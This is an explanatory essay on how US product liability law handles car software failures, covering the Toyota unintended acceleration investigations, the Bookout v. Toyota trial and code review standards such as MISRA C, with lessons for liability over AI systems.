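# What litigation over car software failures teaches about accountability for AI failures

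## What must an injured person prove when software is blamed?

Product liability law lets people injured by a product recover money from the companies that made and sold it. It developed alongside the car. Since the late 1970s, cars have carried embedded software, programs in their built-in computers that controlled first the engine and later the throttle and brakes. These programs can fail without leaving anything for a mechanic to find. Judges, regulators and expert witnesses have spent decades working out who is at fault when a driver blames software for a crash, especially in the lawsuits over Toyotas that drivers said had accelerated by themselves. Fault is even harder to determine with artificial intelligence, because the companies that build it often cannot explain a system's behavior.

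The law discussed here is mainly American state law, which varies from state to state, as Wu notes in *Product Liability Issues in the U.S. and Associated Risk Management* (2015). This section uses one hypothetical example throughout, a car with a computer that should apply the brakes when something blocks the road. One evening the car approaches a stopped truck at 40 miles an hour and does not brake, and the crash injures the car's driver. Mechanics find no broken part, and the car brakes correctly in every later test.

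### From a cable to a computer

In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulled a cable that opened the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Electronic throttle control replaced the cable in the late 1990s. In the system described in the National Academies' *The Electronics-Intensive Automobile*, a pair of sensors reads the pedal and signals a control unit, which commands an electric motor to move the throttle, and another pair of sensors confirms the throttle's position. The change gave carmakers finer control of fuel and emissions and made cruise and stability control cheaper, but it also meant that the driver now controlled the engine through software. In most cars the brake pedal still works through hydraulic lines, though software can often apply the brakes as well.

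A frayed cable or broken spring remains as evidence after a crash. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, federal investigators in a 1989 study of sudden acceleration set aside mechanical faults as an explanation for the unexplained cases because an inspection would have revealed them.

That inference is sound for steel but much weaker for a program. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Computer Science* (2025), a handbook chapter for judges, explains that a computer holds its working data in memory that needs constant power. Switching off the car erases that data, including any errors in it, unless a recorder saved it. An inspection that finds nothing wrong is therefore consistent with either a software fault or a driver's mistake, and other evidence is needed to decide between them.

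### Written rules and learned weights

A hand-written braking program might tell the car to brake fully if it will reach the object ahead in less than 1.5 seconds. At 40 miles an hour that leaves about 27 metres, and hard braking on a dry road stops a car in roughly 20. If a programmer typed 0.5 by mistake, the car would have only about 9 metres and would hit the object. An expert who reads the program can find that number, compare it with the specification and show it to a jury.

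A learned model has no such line. Its behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that training on data has set. To decide whether a camera image shows a vehicle, the model turns the image into a list of brightness values x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes many sums of the form

f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the w's are weights and f is a simple fixed function. The results feed another layer of such sums, then another, until a single score comes out. Engineers train the model by showing it labelled pictures, measuring the error in its scores and nudging the weights in whatever direction shrinks the error, over and over. Nobody picks the weights by hand, and usually none of them stands for anything like "truck".

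Suppose the model gives a stopped truck a score of 0.3, and the car brakes only when the score is above 0.7. The line of code that sets the 0.7 threshold is readable and worked as written. The error is in the 0.3 score, which millions of weights produced together. The training pictures may have included too few trucks at dusk. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the development of such a system into stages, from specifying the problem, preparing data and modelling to testing, deployment and monitoring. A mistake at any stage could lead to the same bad score.

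As a result, the maker may have no explanation to give. An article in CLM, a trade magazine, written for the defence side, warns that claims are starting to be based on this inability to explain. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the ALI Adviser's page on one of the institute's projects, lists "black box" decision-making among the features that make AI liability hard.

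The contrast between written programs and learned models is easy to exaggerate. A learned model always runs inside ordinary code, which can itself be too long for anyone to read through. More than a decade ago, the National Academies put the code in a luxury car at tens of millions of lines. Still, an expert with enough time can in principle trace a written program step by step and identify the wrong instruction, whereas the same expert can trace every multiplication in a learned model and still not know what went wrong.

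### Careless makers and defective products

In a negligence claim, the driver must show that the carmaker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. *Technology Developments and the Risk of Product Liability*, published by In Compliance, gives the three variables usually used to judge reasonable care: the probability of harm, its gravity and the burden of preventing it. Lawyers often write this as an inequality, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm times the size of the loss.

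Suppose one car in 100,000 will at some point fail to brake, and such a crash costs $2 million on average. The expected loss is then $20 per car. Under a cost-benefit test, a maker is negligent if it leaves out an $11 safeguard that would have prevented those crashes, but not if the safeguard costs $50. With software, the probability of failure is hard to estimate, because engineers who cannot reproduce a failure have little idea how often it happens.

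Strict product liability is about the car and not the conduct. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the spread of mass production in the mid-20th century, when courts began to hold makers liable for defective goods even if they had taken all reasonable care. Difficulty of proof was one of the reasons. Someone hurt by an exploding soda bottle cannot reconstruct what went wrong on the bottling line. Under strict liability the driver must show that the car was defective when it left the maker's hands and that the defect caused the injury. (Most courts have declined to treat software sold by itself as a product, according to In Compliance, but a car is one, whatever runs inside it.)

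Strict liability gives an injured person a great advantage for some defects, but it may help little when the defect is a bad design. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, quotes a state appeals court as saying that in design cases there is "no practical difference" between the two claims.

### Three kinds of defect

The usual definitions come from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), which many courts follow although it does not bind them. Its text appears in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

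- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the maker's own design. A worker mounted this car's camera crooked.
- A design defect is in every unit. The engineers chose a braking distance that was too short for all of them.
- Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell users of a danger it knew or should have known about, for instance that the system often misses stopped vehicles.

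Manufacturing defect claims are the easiest to win, because the only question is whether the unit matches its design. Software bugs rarely qualify. Every car of a model normally carries an identical copy of the program, so a bug is usually a design defect, which is harder to prove.

Learned models might upset this sorting. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that they fit the Restatement's definition too well. An airbag's maker intends it to fire at certain physical triggers, and an airbag that meets those specifications has not malfunctioned even if the passenger is hurt. AI developers, by contrast, typically code the safe outcome itself, such as not crashing, as the goal. Every crash then departs from what they intended, so they are liable however careful they were. Geistfeld, the reporter for the institute's AI liability project, calls this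 a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

The worry has some basis in existing legal wording. California's Judicial Council, in *1202. Strict Liability* (2003), quotes a 1978 decision that defines a manufacturing defect as a difference from "the manufacturer's intended result" or from other units of the same line. The model that missed the truck is identical to the copies in every other car, but it plainly did not produce the intended result. A carmaker would reply that the trained model is the design, and that this car matched it. The court's choice of comparison largely decides the claim.

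### When is a design bad enough?

States disagree about the test, and Wu counts five versions. Two of them matter most.

Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative. Sharkey reports that most courts now use some form of this test, but few have adopted the Restatement's version, which always requires the injured person to point to a reasonable alternative design. Plaintiffs usually try to offer one anyway. For example, an expert might say that a radar beside the camera would have detected a truck that the camera missed.

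This test rewards manufacturers for weighing costs against injuries, but jurors can hate them for doing so. In Wu's account of the Ford Pinto case, the jury heard that Ford had weighed the cost of an $11 part against a dollar value for the lives it would save. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later cut to $3.5 million.

The consumer-expectation test requires much less engineering evidence. A product fails the test if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the California instruction, the judge first decides whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about the product in the circumstances of the accident. If they can, jurors use their own judgment to decide whether the product met those expectations. Experts generally may not testify about what consumers expect, and the maker may not defend the design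 with expert evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks. The test can apply even to a complex product, because such a product can fail so badly that anyone can see something was wrong.

This test appeals to a person who cannot say what went wrong inside a computer. A driver who presses the brake pedal and gets no response has a good case under it, because everyone who drives knows what a brake pedal should do. The missed truck is a harder case, because an ordinary buyer may not know what to expect of automatic braking at dusk, at 40 miles an hour. If everyday experience gives no answer, the jury must go back to weighing risks and benefits, which again involves expert testimony.

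*The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune 2024) reports that about half the states have eliminated or restricted the consumer expectations test, and that critics find it vague and open to misuse by juries. Geistfeld wants to bring it back for AI, arguing that consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect perfection, so a crash alone would not prove a defect and the perfection tax would disappear. That seems right, but it would also give makers a reason to write gloomier warnings, which would lower the standard they must meet.

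### How sure, and of what

In most civil cases, the injured person has the burden of proving that the claim is more likely true than not. New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998) instructs jurors that if the evidence on an issue is equally balanced, the party with the burden has failed to prove it. The standard applies to each element separately, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Burden of Proof*, so strong proof of a defect does not make up for weak proof of causation. California is unusual in moving part of the burden to the maker in some design cases.

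An injured person must prove both general causation, meaning that a defect can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this particular harm. An expert might put the braking computer on a test bench, stop one of its programs and show that the brake command never goes out. That is good evidence of general causation, but it doesn't show whether the program stopped on the evening of the crash or something else went wrong, such as mud covering the camera, and the driver loses if the two explanations are equally likely.

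Before an expert can testify to a jury, a judge must decide whether to allow the testimony. Federal courts use the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court decision, and many states use something similar. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, requires the side offering an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The current wording dates from December 2023 and took a committee six years, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), a history by the committee's reporter.

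A judge may exclude the testimony of an expert who has found many flaws in a program but has never made the car fail. Even if the flaws are real, the claim that they caused this crash may look to the judge like a guess. Without the expert, the plaintiff often has no case, and the maker wins summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* states in its 2011 edition that plaintiffs who lose their expert proof on a crucial issue cannot win and usually cannot even reach a jury.

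### What a settlement settles

Cases that survive this stage tend to settle. A settlement is a contract in which the defendant pays, the plaintiff drops the claim and usually neither side admits anything. A company may prefer a known price to the risk of a trial because it believes it was at fault, or only because it fears an angry jury or years of legal fees. Toyota agreed to pay $1.6 billion, by Wu's figures, for owners' financial losses while the cause of the crashes was still in dispute. Later plaintiffs generally cannot use such a payment to prove that the settled claim was valid.

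A jury verdict decides the facts between the parties, but jurors rarely give reasons, and their verdict does not bind the next court. Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, which a case never reaches if it settles after the verdict. In the best-known Toyota trial, in Oklahoma, the jury awarded $3 million, and the parties settled just before it was to consider punitive damages. As a result, much of the written reasoning about car software comes from pretrial rulings, in which a judge decides whether a jury *could* find a defect, not whether there was one.

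### Four questions inside "who is at fault?"

People who ask who was at fault in a crash like the one with the truck are usually asking several questions, which may have different answers.

- Was there a defect? Strict liability depends on it.
- Did the defect cause this harm? A claim for the driver's injuries fails without causation, whatever else the evidence shows.
- Was the maker careless? The evidence is in how the company designed and tested the system, and much of it exists on paper whether or not anyone ever finds the fault.
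- Did the maker hide what it knew? This matters for fraud claims, for punitive damages and for regulators, and internal emails may answer it.

An injured person's case is much easier to prove when the defect is in a physical part. General Motors' ignition switches could slip out of position and stall the engine, and anyone who doubted this could test a switch by turning it by hand. According to Wu, the company's engineers apparently knew of the problem, and an internal email compared the 90-cent cost of a sturdier switch with the 10 to 15 cents it would save in warranty claims.

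Nobody can point to the fault in a program that failed once and then worked, or in a model with several million weights. A company's records may prove that it tested too little, and its emails may prove that it knew of a problem, but the defect itself must still be inferred, and its part in the crash can only be shown to be probable. In the car cases, and now in the AI cases, courts must work out which of these four questions they can still answer when no one can identify the faulty line, and who should bear the loss when they can't answer them.

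## What did experts find in Toyota's throttle software, and did it cause the crashes?

Toyota moved the Camry to electronic throttle control in the 2002 model year. By early 2010 the company had recalled millions of vehicles for two mechanical faults, floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal and pedals that stuck, and members of Congress were asking whether software was a third cause of unintended acceleration. Two teams of engineers then read the program in one model, the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, and between them documented how the software's protections could fail. Neither team found a car that accelerated by itself, so some people still dispute what caused the crashes.

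### What NASA could check

In March 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, brought in NASA engineers and reimbursed NASA for the work. NASA reported the results in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

The engineers began with the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA had received from drivers about all makes of vehicle between 2000 and 2010. Reviewers classed 9,698 as unintended acceleration, meaning any acceleration the driver did not purposely cause, and 3,054 of those concerned Toyotas. After the switch to electronic throttles, some Toyota models drew slightly more reports and others drew fewer. The total rose with publicity. More than half of the Camry reports described a throttle that seemed to open wide for no known reason, and usually nobody found a fault afterwards.

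So the team considered what would have to go wrong for the throttle to open that far without leaving a trouble code, the record a car's computer stores when it detects a fault. They came up with two possibilities.

One possible cause was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together produced the same signals as a driver pressing the pedal. A pedal from a complainant's car had one of these faults, a tin whisker (a hair-thin crystal of metal) that connected two sensor signals. It made the car jerky, but the throttle still closed when the driver lifted off. A runaway would need a second fault, at a precise resistance and at the right moment. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) adds a good argument against this explanation. Most such pairs of faults would miss the narrow range and trigger a trouble code, so if the faults were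 causing runaways, repair records should show many more cases where they only triggered a code. NHTSA found no sign of such cases.

The other possibility was a software malfunction. The main processor would have to open the throttle while still managing fuel and spark correctly, without the monitoring chip detecting the fault. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools and modelled the throttle logic, but found no way for this to happen.

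In its appendix on software, NASA acknowledged gaps in the search. The tool for checking whether programs finish on time could not handle multitasking or interrupts, and the engine computer relies on both. The tool also could not handle recursion, in which a function calls itself directly or through other functions, and the team left some of the recursion unanalysed. Late in the study, the engineers built a version of the whole program that they could test automatically, but they had time only for preliminary checks.

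NASA concluded only what its work supported, that the electronics were not a likely cause of large throttle openings. It said that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, and that a lack of proof against it "does not vindicate the system". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful when the study came out in February 2011. He announced: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." In the same press release, which is still on its website under a later date, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) stated that NASA had found no electronic flaw capable of producing the large throttle openings behind dangerous incidents. But NASA had described such a flaw, the double sensor fault, and called it improbable, not impossible.

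### One bit in the 2005 Camry

Lawyers suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, who presented his findings to a jury in 2013 in the slides *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. His team spent about 18 months with the code, in a secure room in Maryland and under confidentiality agreements. (Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, puts it at more than 20 months.) They built on NASA's review and also had the monitor chip's program, which NASA lacked. The supplier, Denso, had written that program, and Toyota did not have a copy.

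The main processor runs 24 programs, called tasks, side by side. For example, one measures wheel speed and another fires the spark plug in cylinder 1. An operating system gives each task its turn and keeps track of them with one bit per task. If the bit is 1, the task runs when its turn comes. In what engineers call task death, something changes the bit to 0 and the task doesn't run again until the computer restarts, while the other 23 keep running.

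A bit can change because of an electrical disturbance or a stray particle, or because faulty software writes a value to the wrong place in memory. To guard against this, Toyota kept second copies of many important values so the program could check each value against its copy. According to Barr, it kept no second copy of the operating system's task bits, or of the number that tells the throttle how far to open. The memory also had no hardware to detect and correct flipped bits. NASA's engineers had counted that hardware among the system's protections because, Barr says, somebody had told them it was there.

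He thought the stack was one likely source of trouble. The stack is scratch space where running functions keep temporary data. If it outgrows its allotted space, it overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which in the Camry was the operating system's own data. Toyota had set aside 4,096 bytes and told NASA that the program would use at most 41% of them. In its software appendix, NASA traced that figure to an analysis tool, which had calculated a maximum of 1,688 bytes. But according to its manual, the tool did not work on programs with recursion, which Toyota's program contained. Toyota had dealt with the problem by allotting more than twice the estimate.

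Barr recalculated the program's maximum stack use, adding about 350 functions that Toyota had left out, calls that the tool had missed, and the memory that the operating system needs to switch between tasks. His total was 94% of the stack, without counting any recursion. That leaves about 250 bytes free, which is a poor margin for a safety-critical program but not an overflow. Toyota told NASA that no path through the code recursed more than once. Barr's figure makes an overflow plausible but doesn't show that one happened.

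The most important task is one Barr called Task X. It reads the accelerator pedal, calculates how far the throttle should open and stores the result. A separate motor control task then reads that value and moves the throttle. If Task X stops running when the stored value is 50%, the motor control task holds the throttle at 50% even after the driver lifts off the accelerator, because Task X is no longer updating the value.

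Toyota had built in five fail-safe modes for faults in the throttle system, which limited how far the throttle could open, cut the fuel or shut the engine off. All five were inside Task X, as was most of the code that recorded faults, so the failure that took away the driver's control also disabled these protections. This made Task X a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone can defeat a system's protections.

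Two protections remained outside Task X. One was a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it. A good design resets the timer only after checking that every task is running. Toyota's program reset it from a clock signal that did not depend on most of the tasks, so the watchdog could not detect when one of those tasks stopped.

The monitor chip has a function called the brake echo check. If Task X is dead and the driver presses or releases the brake, the chip detects that the main processor has not responded. About 200 milliseconds later it closes the throttle to idle, and about three seconds after that it stalls the engine. The check is triggered only by a change in the brake's state, so a driver who already has a foot on the brake when Task X dies must take it completely off the pedal, in a car that will not slow down, before the check works.

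Toyota's expert called the brake echo check a designed fail-safe. Barr replied that nobody would design a fail-safe that waits for the driver to act after the acceleration has begun, and then may require the driver to stop braking. He proposed instead a rule in the monitor chip that would restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the inputs and enough spare memory, and he put the added cost per car at $0.00. That figure omits the cost of writing and testing the rule, which is tiny when spread over a whole fleet. Under a risk-utility test, this alternative design is about as strong as a plaintiff could present. Barr also told the jury that Toyota had done better in other cars, with a stronger watchdog in the 2005 Prius and a stack monitor in the cheaper 2005 Corolla.

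### What happened when engineers stopped the tasks

Both sides tested much of this in a real car by stopping tasks on purpose and recording what the car did. The results in Barr's slides draw on tests by the plaintiffs' side and by Toyota's software expert, a Mr. Arora. Koopman's slides about the trial (2014) list Arora's employer as the consulting firm Exponent.

Fifteen of the 24 task deaths went undetected in at least one test, and the watchdog caught only one. Eight of those fifteen tasks control the spark plugs, and losing one of them would probably reduce engine power. The death of Task X was more dangerous. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car went past 90 after the task died, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. In another, the driver was braking lightly when the task died. The car kept going at about 45 mph, the accelerator no longer had any effect, and no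 fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver's foot came fully off the brake.

These results are strong evidence of general causation. If Task X stops running with the throttle open, a Camry can accelerate unintentionally, and its protections may not stop it. The tests are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the testers shut down the task themselves and nobody saw one stop on its own. In every test Barr discussed at trial, the brake echo check did intervene once the driver pressed or released the brake.

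Barr answered that no testing programme could cover every possibility. Each of 24 tasks can be running or stopped, which gives 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) combinations, and each combination can occur at any speed and pedal position. He is right that a few dozen tests can't show that such a design is safe, but they also can't show that an untested combination caused a particular crash.

### Bookout v. Toyota

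In September 2007, Jean Bookout, who was 76, was leaving Highway 69 in Oklahoma in her 2005 Camry, with Barbara Schwarz as her passenger. She braked for the exit, but somewhere on the ramp, which is at least a thousand feet long, she lost control of the car's speed. The crash killed Schwarz and injured Bookout.

The case reached a jury in October 2013. The plaintiffs had two software experts. Barr testified about the code, and Philip Koopman, an academic specialist in embedded software, testified about the safety architecture. Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and found the brake too late, according to a news report that Koopman quotes.

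Barr told the jury openly that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He argued by elimination that Task X had more likely than not died:

- Another expert had calculated from the scene that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. The tyres had left about 150 feet of skid marks.
- An account attributed to Schwarz described an alert driver who was using the brakes.
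- Photographs gave no sign of a floor mat trapping the pedal.
- Inspections found no mechanical fault.
- There was no record of a software fault, but Toyota's design would not have kept one.

Barr also had an explanation for why the brakes did not save her. The engine produces a vacuum that helps the brakes, and a driver who pumps the brake pedal with the throttle wide open uses it up. NASA had reported the same effect. In NHTSA's demonstration, a six-cylinder Camry without the vacuum could still slow at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity if the driver pressed the brake pedal with 112 pounds of force. At that rate, a car needs about 37 metres to stop from 30 mph, compared with about 11 in ordinary hard braking. Barr added that many people who pump the brakes never fully release the pedal, so the brake echo check would not have acted.

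The argument that software caused the crash depends on ruling out other causes. The photographs and inspections are decent evidence against a floor mat or a broken part, but pedal error is harder to rule out. Although the skid marks show hard braking, Toyota's version also ends with Bookout on the brake. The stopping distance is better evidence because it suggests that the throttle was open while the brakes were on. Either the death of Task X or a foot pressing both pedals could have caused that, and the only evidence against a foot on both pedals was the account of what the driver did. The missing fault record doesn't support either side.

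The jury found against Toyota on 24 October, according to *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013). It awarded the $3 million and decided that the company had acted with "reckless disregard", which would have allowed punitive damages if the parties had not settled first. One of the lawyers in the case told Safety Research & Strategies that jurors had talked about the case afterwards and had clearly been ready to punish Toyota. In a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr pointed out that no earlier jury had heard any opinion about defects in Toyota's software, and wrote that this jury had decided that those defects directly caused the crash. The jury did decide that, but the verdict does not show which parts of the engineering evidence the jurors believed.

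Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, read part of the transcript soon after the trial. He wrote to other specialists that he had not yet managed to get a clear idea of what the code inspection had identified (Ladkin, 2013, *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*).

### Where was the driver's foot?

David Cummings, an engineer, published the most detailed critique of Barr's theory in a peer-reviewed article in 2016, which examined the published testimony and slides. In a later column, *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (Cummings, 2017), he wrote that the jury "reached the wrong verdict". Several carmakers have hired his company since he reviewed the trial materials. He has not seen Toyota's code and assumes Barr's description of it is accurate.

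Cummings argues that even if the software worked exactly as Barr said, it would not have caused this crash. For the software to cause it, a bit had to flip and stop Task X while the throttle command was large, and the brake echo check had to fail to help. Cummings then considers each place Bookout's foot could have been when the task stopped.

- **On the accelerator.** When she moved to the brake, the brake state changed. The brake echo check would have closed the throttle 200 milliseconds later, and the brakes would have stopped the car.
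- **On the brake.** She must have left the accelerator first. Task X appears to run every 8 milliseconds, so if her foot took a fifth of a second to cross between the pedals, the task had about 25 chances to set the throttle to idle. When it died, it left the throttle closed.
- **On neither pedal.** The throttle was again at idle, unless the task died in the few milliseconds after she lifted off. Even then, her next press on the brake would have triggered the check.

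The facts of the drive further weaken Barr's explanation. Bookout had just braked for the exit, so the throttle was probably at idle when she reached the ramp, where the acceleration allegedly began.

Barr's testimony contains two possible replies. The first is that the brake echo check was not completely reliable, for several reasons given in his written report, though he could not list them on the stand without looking them up. The second is that one memory error can cause more damage elsewhere, like a ricocheting bullet, so the event that killed Task X might also have written a large number into the throttle command. The argument about the driver's foot would then not apply. Cummings objects that Barr named no bug that had ever altered that number and gave no evidence that the two places were close together in memory. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both happening is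 the product of their probabilities, so two errors with a chance of one in a million each would have a one in a trillion chance of happening together.

The multiplication weakens Barr's theory less than it seems to, because a court has to compare explanations for a crash that has already happened, and pedal errors on exit ramps are rare too. But that comparison requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each explanation is, and nobody has produced one for the double error. The double error also did not occur in the car tests that Barr showed, in which the testers only stopped tasks. The argument about the foot is stronger, and it seems to leave Barr's theory dependent on the ricochet. His report of more than 800 pages might contain an answer, but it is not public.

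None of this shows that the design was sound. Cummings's argument about the crash holds even if the task bits had no protection, the fail-safes were all in the task whose failure they were supposed to guard against, and the watchdog missed most task deaths. Barr's findings on these points rest on the code and partly on tests in cars, some of them by Toyota's own expert, so it is reasonable to treat them as established. Whether Task X died on that ramp in 2007 remains uncertain. A jury found that it more likely than not did, but a careful engineer could reasonably find the evidence too weak.

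In the column, Cummings goes further and attacks the criticisms of the code's quality. Koopman had testified, without having seen the code, that its roughly 10,000 global variables (values that any part of a program can change) were a sign of poor quality, and that the right academic number was zero. Cummings downloaded a program from Koopman's own research group and counted at least 68 in 8,552 lines, a rate that would give 7,951 in a million lines, the size of Toyota's code. Koopman's own group had not met his standard of zero, which is a fair warning about numbers that sound like firm limits. The comparison is weaker as a defence of Toyota, because a university research program does not control a car's throttle. Cummings also disputes the count of coding-rule violations and the plaintiffs' estimate that Toyota's fleet would produce an unintended acceleration every week or two.

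Koopman published a rebuttal on the same website within weeks. An engineer in the mailing-list discussion *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* sided with the plaintiffs on different grounds, writing that Toyota had every opportunity to challenge the evidence at trial and "folded" after the verdict because its design was not defensible in court. That is probably a fair reading of Toyota's legal position, but the settlement isn't evidence of what happened on the ramp.

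### The wrong pedal

The rival explanation, that drivers pressed the wrong pedal, predates the Toyota cases. National Academies reviewers, whom the Department of Transportation had asked to examine NHTSA's investigations, describe how the agency handled the Audi 5000 in the 1980s. Drivers reported unintended acceleration in that car at a rate of 556 per 100,000 vehicles, against an average of 28 for all makes. They often said the brakes had failed at the same moment. Investigators found no combination of faults that could cause both and leave no trace, and they concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. They suspected that the unfamiliar layout of the pedals and seat contributed, along with an electronic idle control that made the engine surge and may have startled drivers.

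Better evidence for pedal error came after many carmakers began to fit a lock that keeps an automatic car in park until the driver presses the brake. Reports of sudden acceleration in driveways and car parks then fell substantially. Pedal error easily explains the drop, whereas an engine fault should not depend on where the driver's foot was before the car moved off.

All of this predates electronic throttles, and NHTSA later used patterns from the 1980s to sort new complaints, so it risked finding only what it expected. The reviewers also note that the agency looks for defects that pose a demonstrable hazard on the road and does not try to work out every way a car's electronics might fail.

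Crash recorders provided a more direct check. They store a car's speed, accelerator position and brake-light switch state for the last seconds before an impact. In 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 vehicles after crashes that people had blamed on unintended acceleration.

| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
| Accelerator trapped by a floor mat | 1 |
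| Probable pedal error | 39 |

The recorder showed no braking in 29 of the 39 pedal-error cases, and in six more it showed braking only in the last second or so. The driver had held the accelerator down or pressed it harder in 35 of the 39 cases. The driver was 65 or older in 24 of them.

Some parties disputed whether Toyota's recorders could be trusted. NHTSA checked them against instruments on a test track and against the damage at crash scenes, and had high confidence in them. But none of the checks it lists involved stopping a task in the engine computer, such as Task X, the program that reads the accelerator. The checks therefore don't rule out that a recorder could store an old pedal value after Task X stops, if it depends on that computer for its pedal data. Explaining 39 crashes this way would require many such failures, and most of the crashes happened at parking speeds to drivers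 who were trying to stop.

Pedal error is the much more likely cause of most complaints about Toyotas, but it is less clear whether it caused Bookout's crash. More than two-thirds of the 39 incidents began at 15 mph or less, and over half began during parking. NHTSA attributed the few long, high-speed incidents to floor mats rather than pedal error, but there was no sign of a trapped pedal in Bookout's car. Her crash on an exit ramp fits neither group well. Her age matches the pattern, but that is weak evidence unless we know how many Camry drivers are as old as she was.

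Data from her car's recorder might have settled where her foot was, but according to NASA, the recorder in the 2005 Camry does not store anything from before a crash.

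## By what standards was the code judged, and what do violations prove?

No expert could show the Bookout jury which instruction had failed, so the plaintiffs spent much of the trial on how Toyota had written and checked its program. Their experts measured it against published rules, numerical scores and Toyota's own procedures. The results are good evidence about how careful Toyota was but much weaker evidence about what caused the crash, where the number of rules Toyota broke hardly matters compared with which ones it broke.

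### Reading the code under guard

Federal courts sent their Toyota acceleration cases to one judge, James Selna of California, who set the conditions for source code review. The conditions appear in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Case Protective Order* (2011), though the court blacked out most of the security details in the public copy. The code stayed in a locked room with a safe. The room opened in two shifts on weekdays and one on Sundays, and a neutral administrator looked after the computers. Reviewers could make only the working electronic copies they needed for analysis. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to give Toyota ten days' notice of each new person and five business days' notice of each analysis tool. Toyota could object to either, but it could not see the experts' own work.

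Carmakers have a legitimate reason to want such rules, since a rival could learn a lot from an engine program. In a lawsuit over Ford's MyFord Touch system in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the two sides drew up a similar agreement, the *Stipulation for Protective Order*.

The restrictions also affected what the jury heard, because they kept Koopman from seeing the code. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records an exchange out of the jury's hearing in which Toyota's lawyers said that Selna had limited access to 12 plaintiffs' experts across all the cases, and that the Oklahoma team already had three or four of them. The trial judge told the jurors that Toyota had opposed Koopman's request for access and that Selna had refused it. Koopman therefore based his opinions about code quality on summaries by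 NASA and by Barr. Toyota objected that he was repeating another witness, but the judge let him testify under the normal rule that experts may rely on other experts' work. Koopman's testimony therefore did not independently confirm what Barr had found in the code.

A reviewer who gets into the room needs more than the program text:

- The company's list of known faults, because faults tend to cluster in a few files.
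- The executable program that actually ran in the car.
- The tools and settings that turn the text into that executable. If a rebuilt program matches the one in the car bit for bit, the reviewer has the right files and all of them.
- The version history. If version 2.2 happened to remove a fault, reading version 2.2 tells nobody about the cars still running 2.1.

Selna's order defined source code broadly enough to include build files and executables. But Barr found that Toyota had no bug-tracking system, so there was no proper fault list to request. Toyota also could not hand over the monitor chip's program because it did not have it. A Toyota engineer, Mr. Ishii, said in a deposition that the company did no design review of that program.

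### Seven thousand violations or eighty thousand

The best-known standard was MISRA C, a set of coding rules that a motor-industry group first published in 1998. Most embedded software is written in C, a language that permits many dangerous instructions. Koopman gave the jury the example of "a == b", which tests whether two values are equal, and "a = b", which copies the second value over the first. A programmer who omits one equals sign when checking whether the car has reached its set speed will instead overwrite the measured speed. MISRA C bans using the single sign in such a test. Koopman conceded that Toyota had not made this mistake.

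Programmers may break a MISRA rule for a good reason if they write the reason down. Koopman told the jury that the accepted number of unexplained violations is zero. NASA had counted 7,134 in the 2005 Camry, and Barr counted 81,514, or about one for every four lines of code.

The two counts are consistent because NASA's tool could check only 35 rules, 14 of which the program broke, while Barr checked the full 2004 edition. NASA's total of 7,134 violations is also less alarming than it sounds. In NASA's own breakdown, three rules about macros account for 7,037 of them. A macro is a shorthand that the computer expands before it translates the program. Careless use of macros makes code hard to read, but it is weak evidence that the software could cause an open throttle.

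Two of the violations on Barr's slides matter more than the total, which was in the thousands. MISRA C forbids recursion, which makes it hard to know how much memory the stack will need. It also forbids ignoring error codes, and Toyota's program discarded most of the codes its operating system returned. According to Koopman, these included the codes that would have reported task death. Both violations bear directly on the failure Barr described. An expert could have given a better, though less dramatic, presentation by leading with them and leaving out the total.

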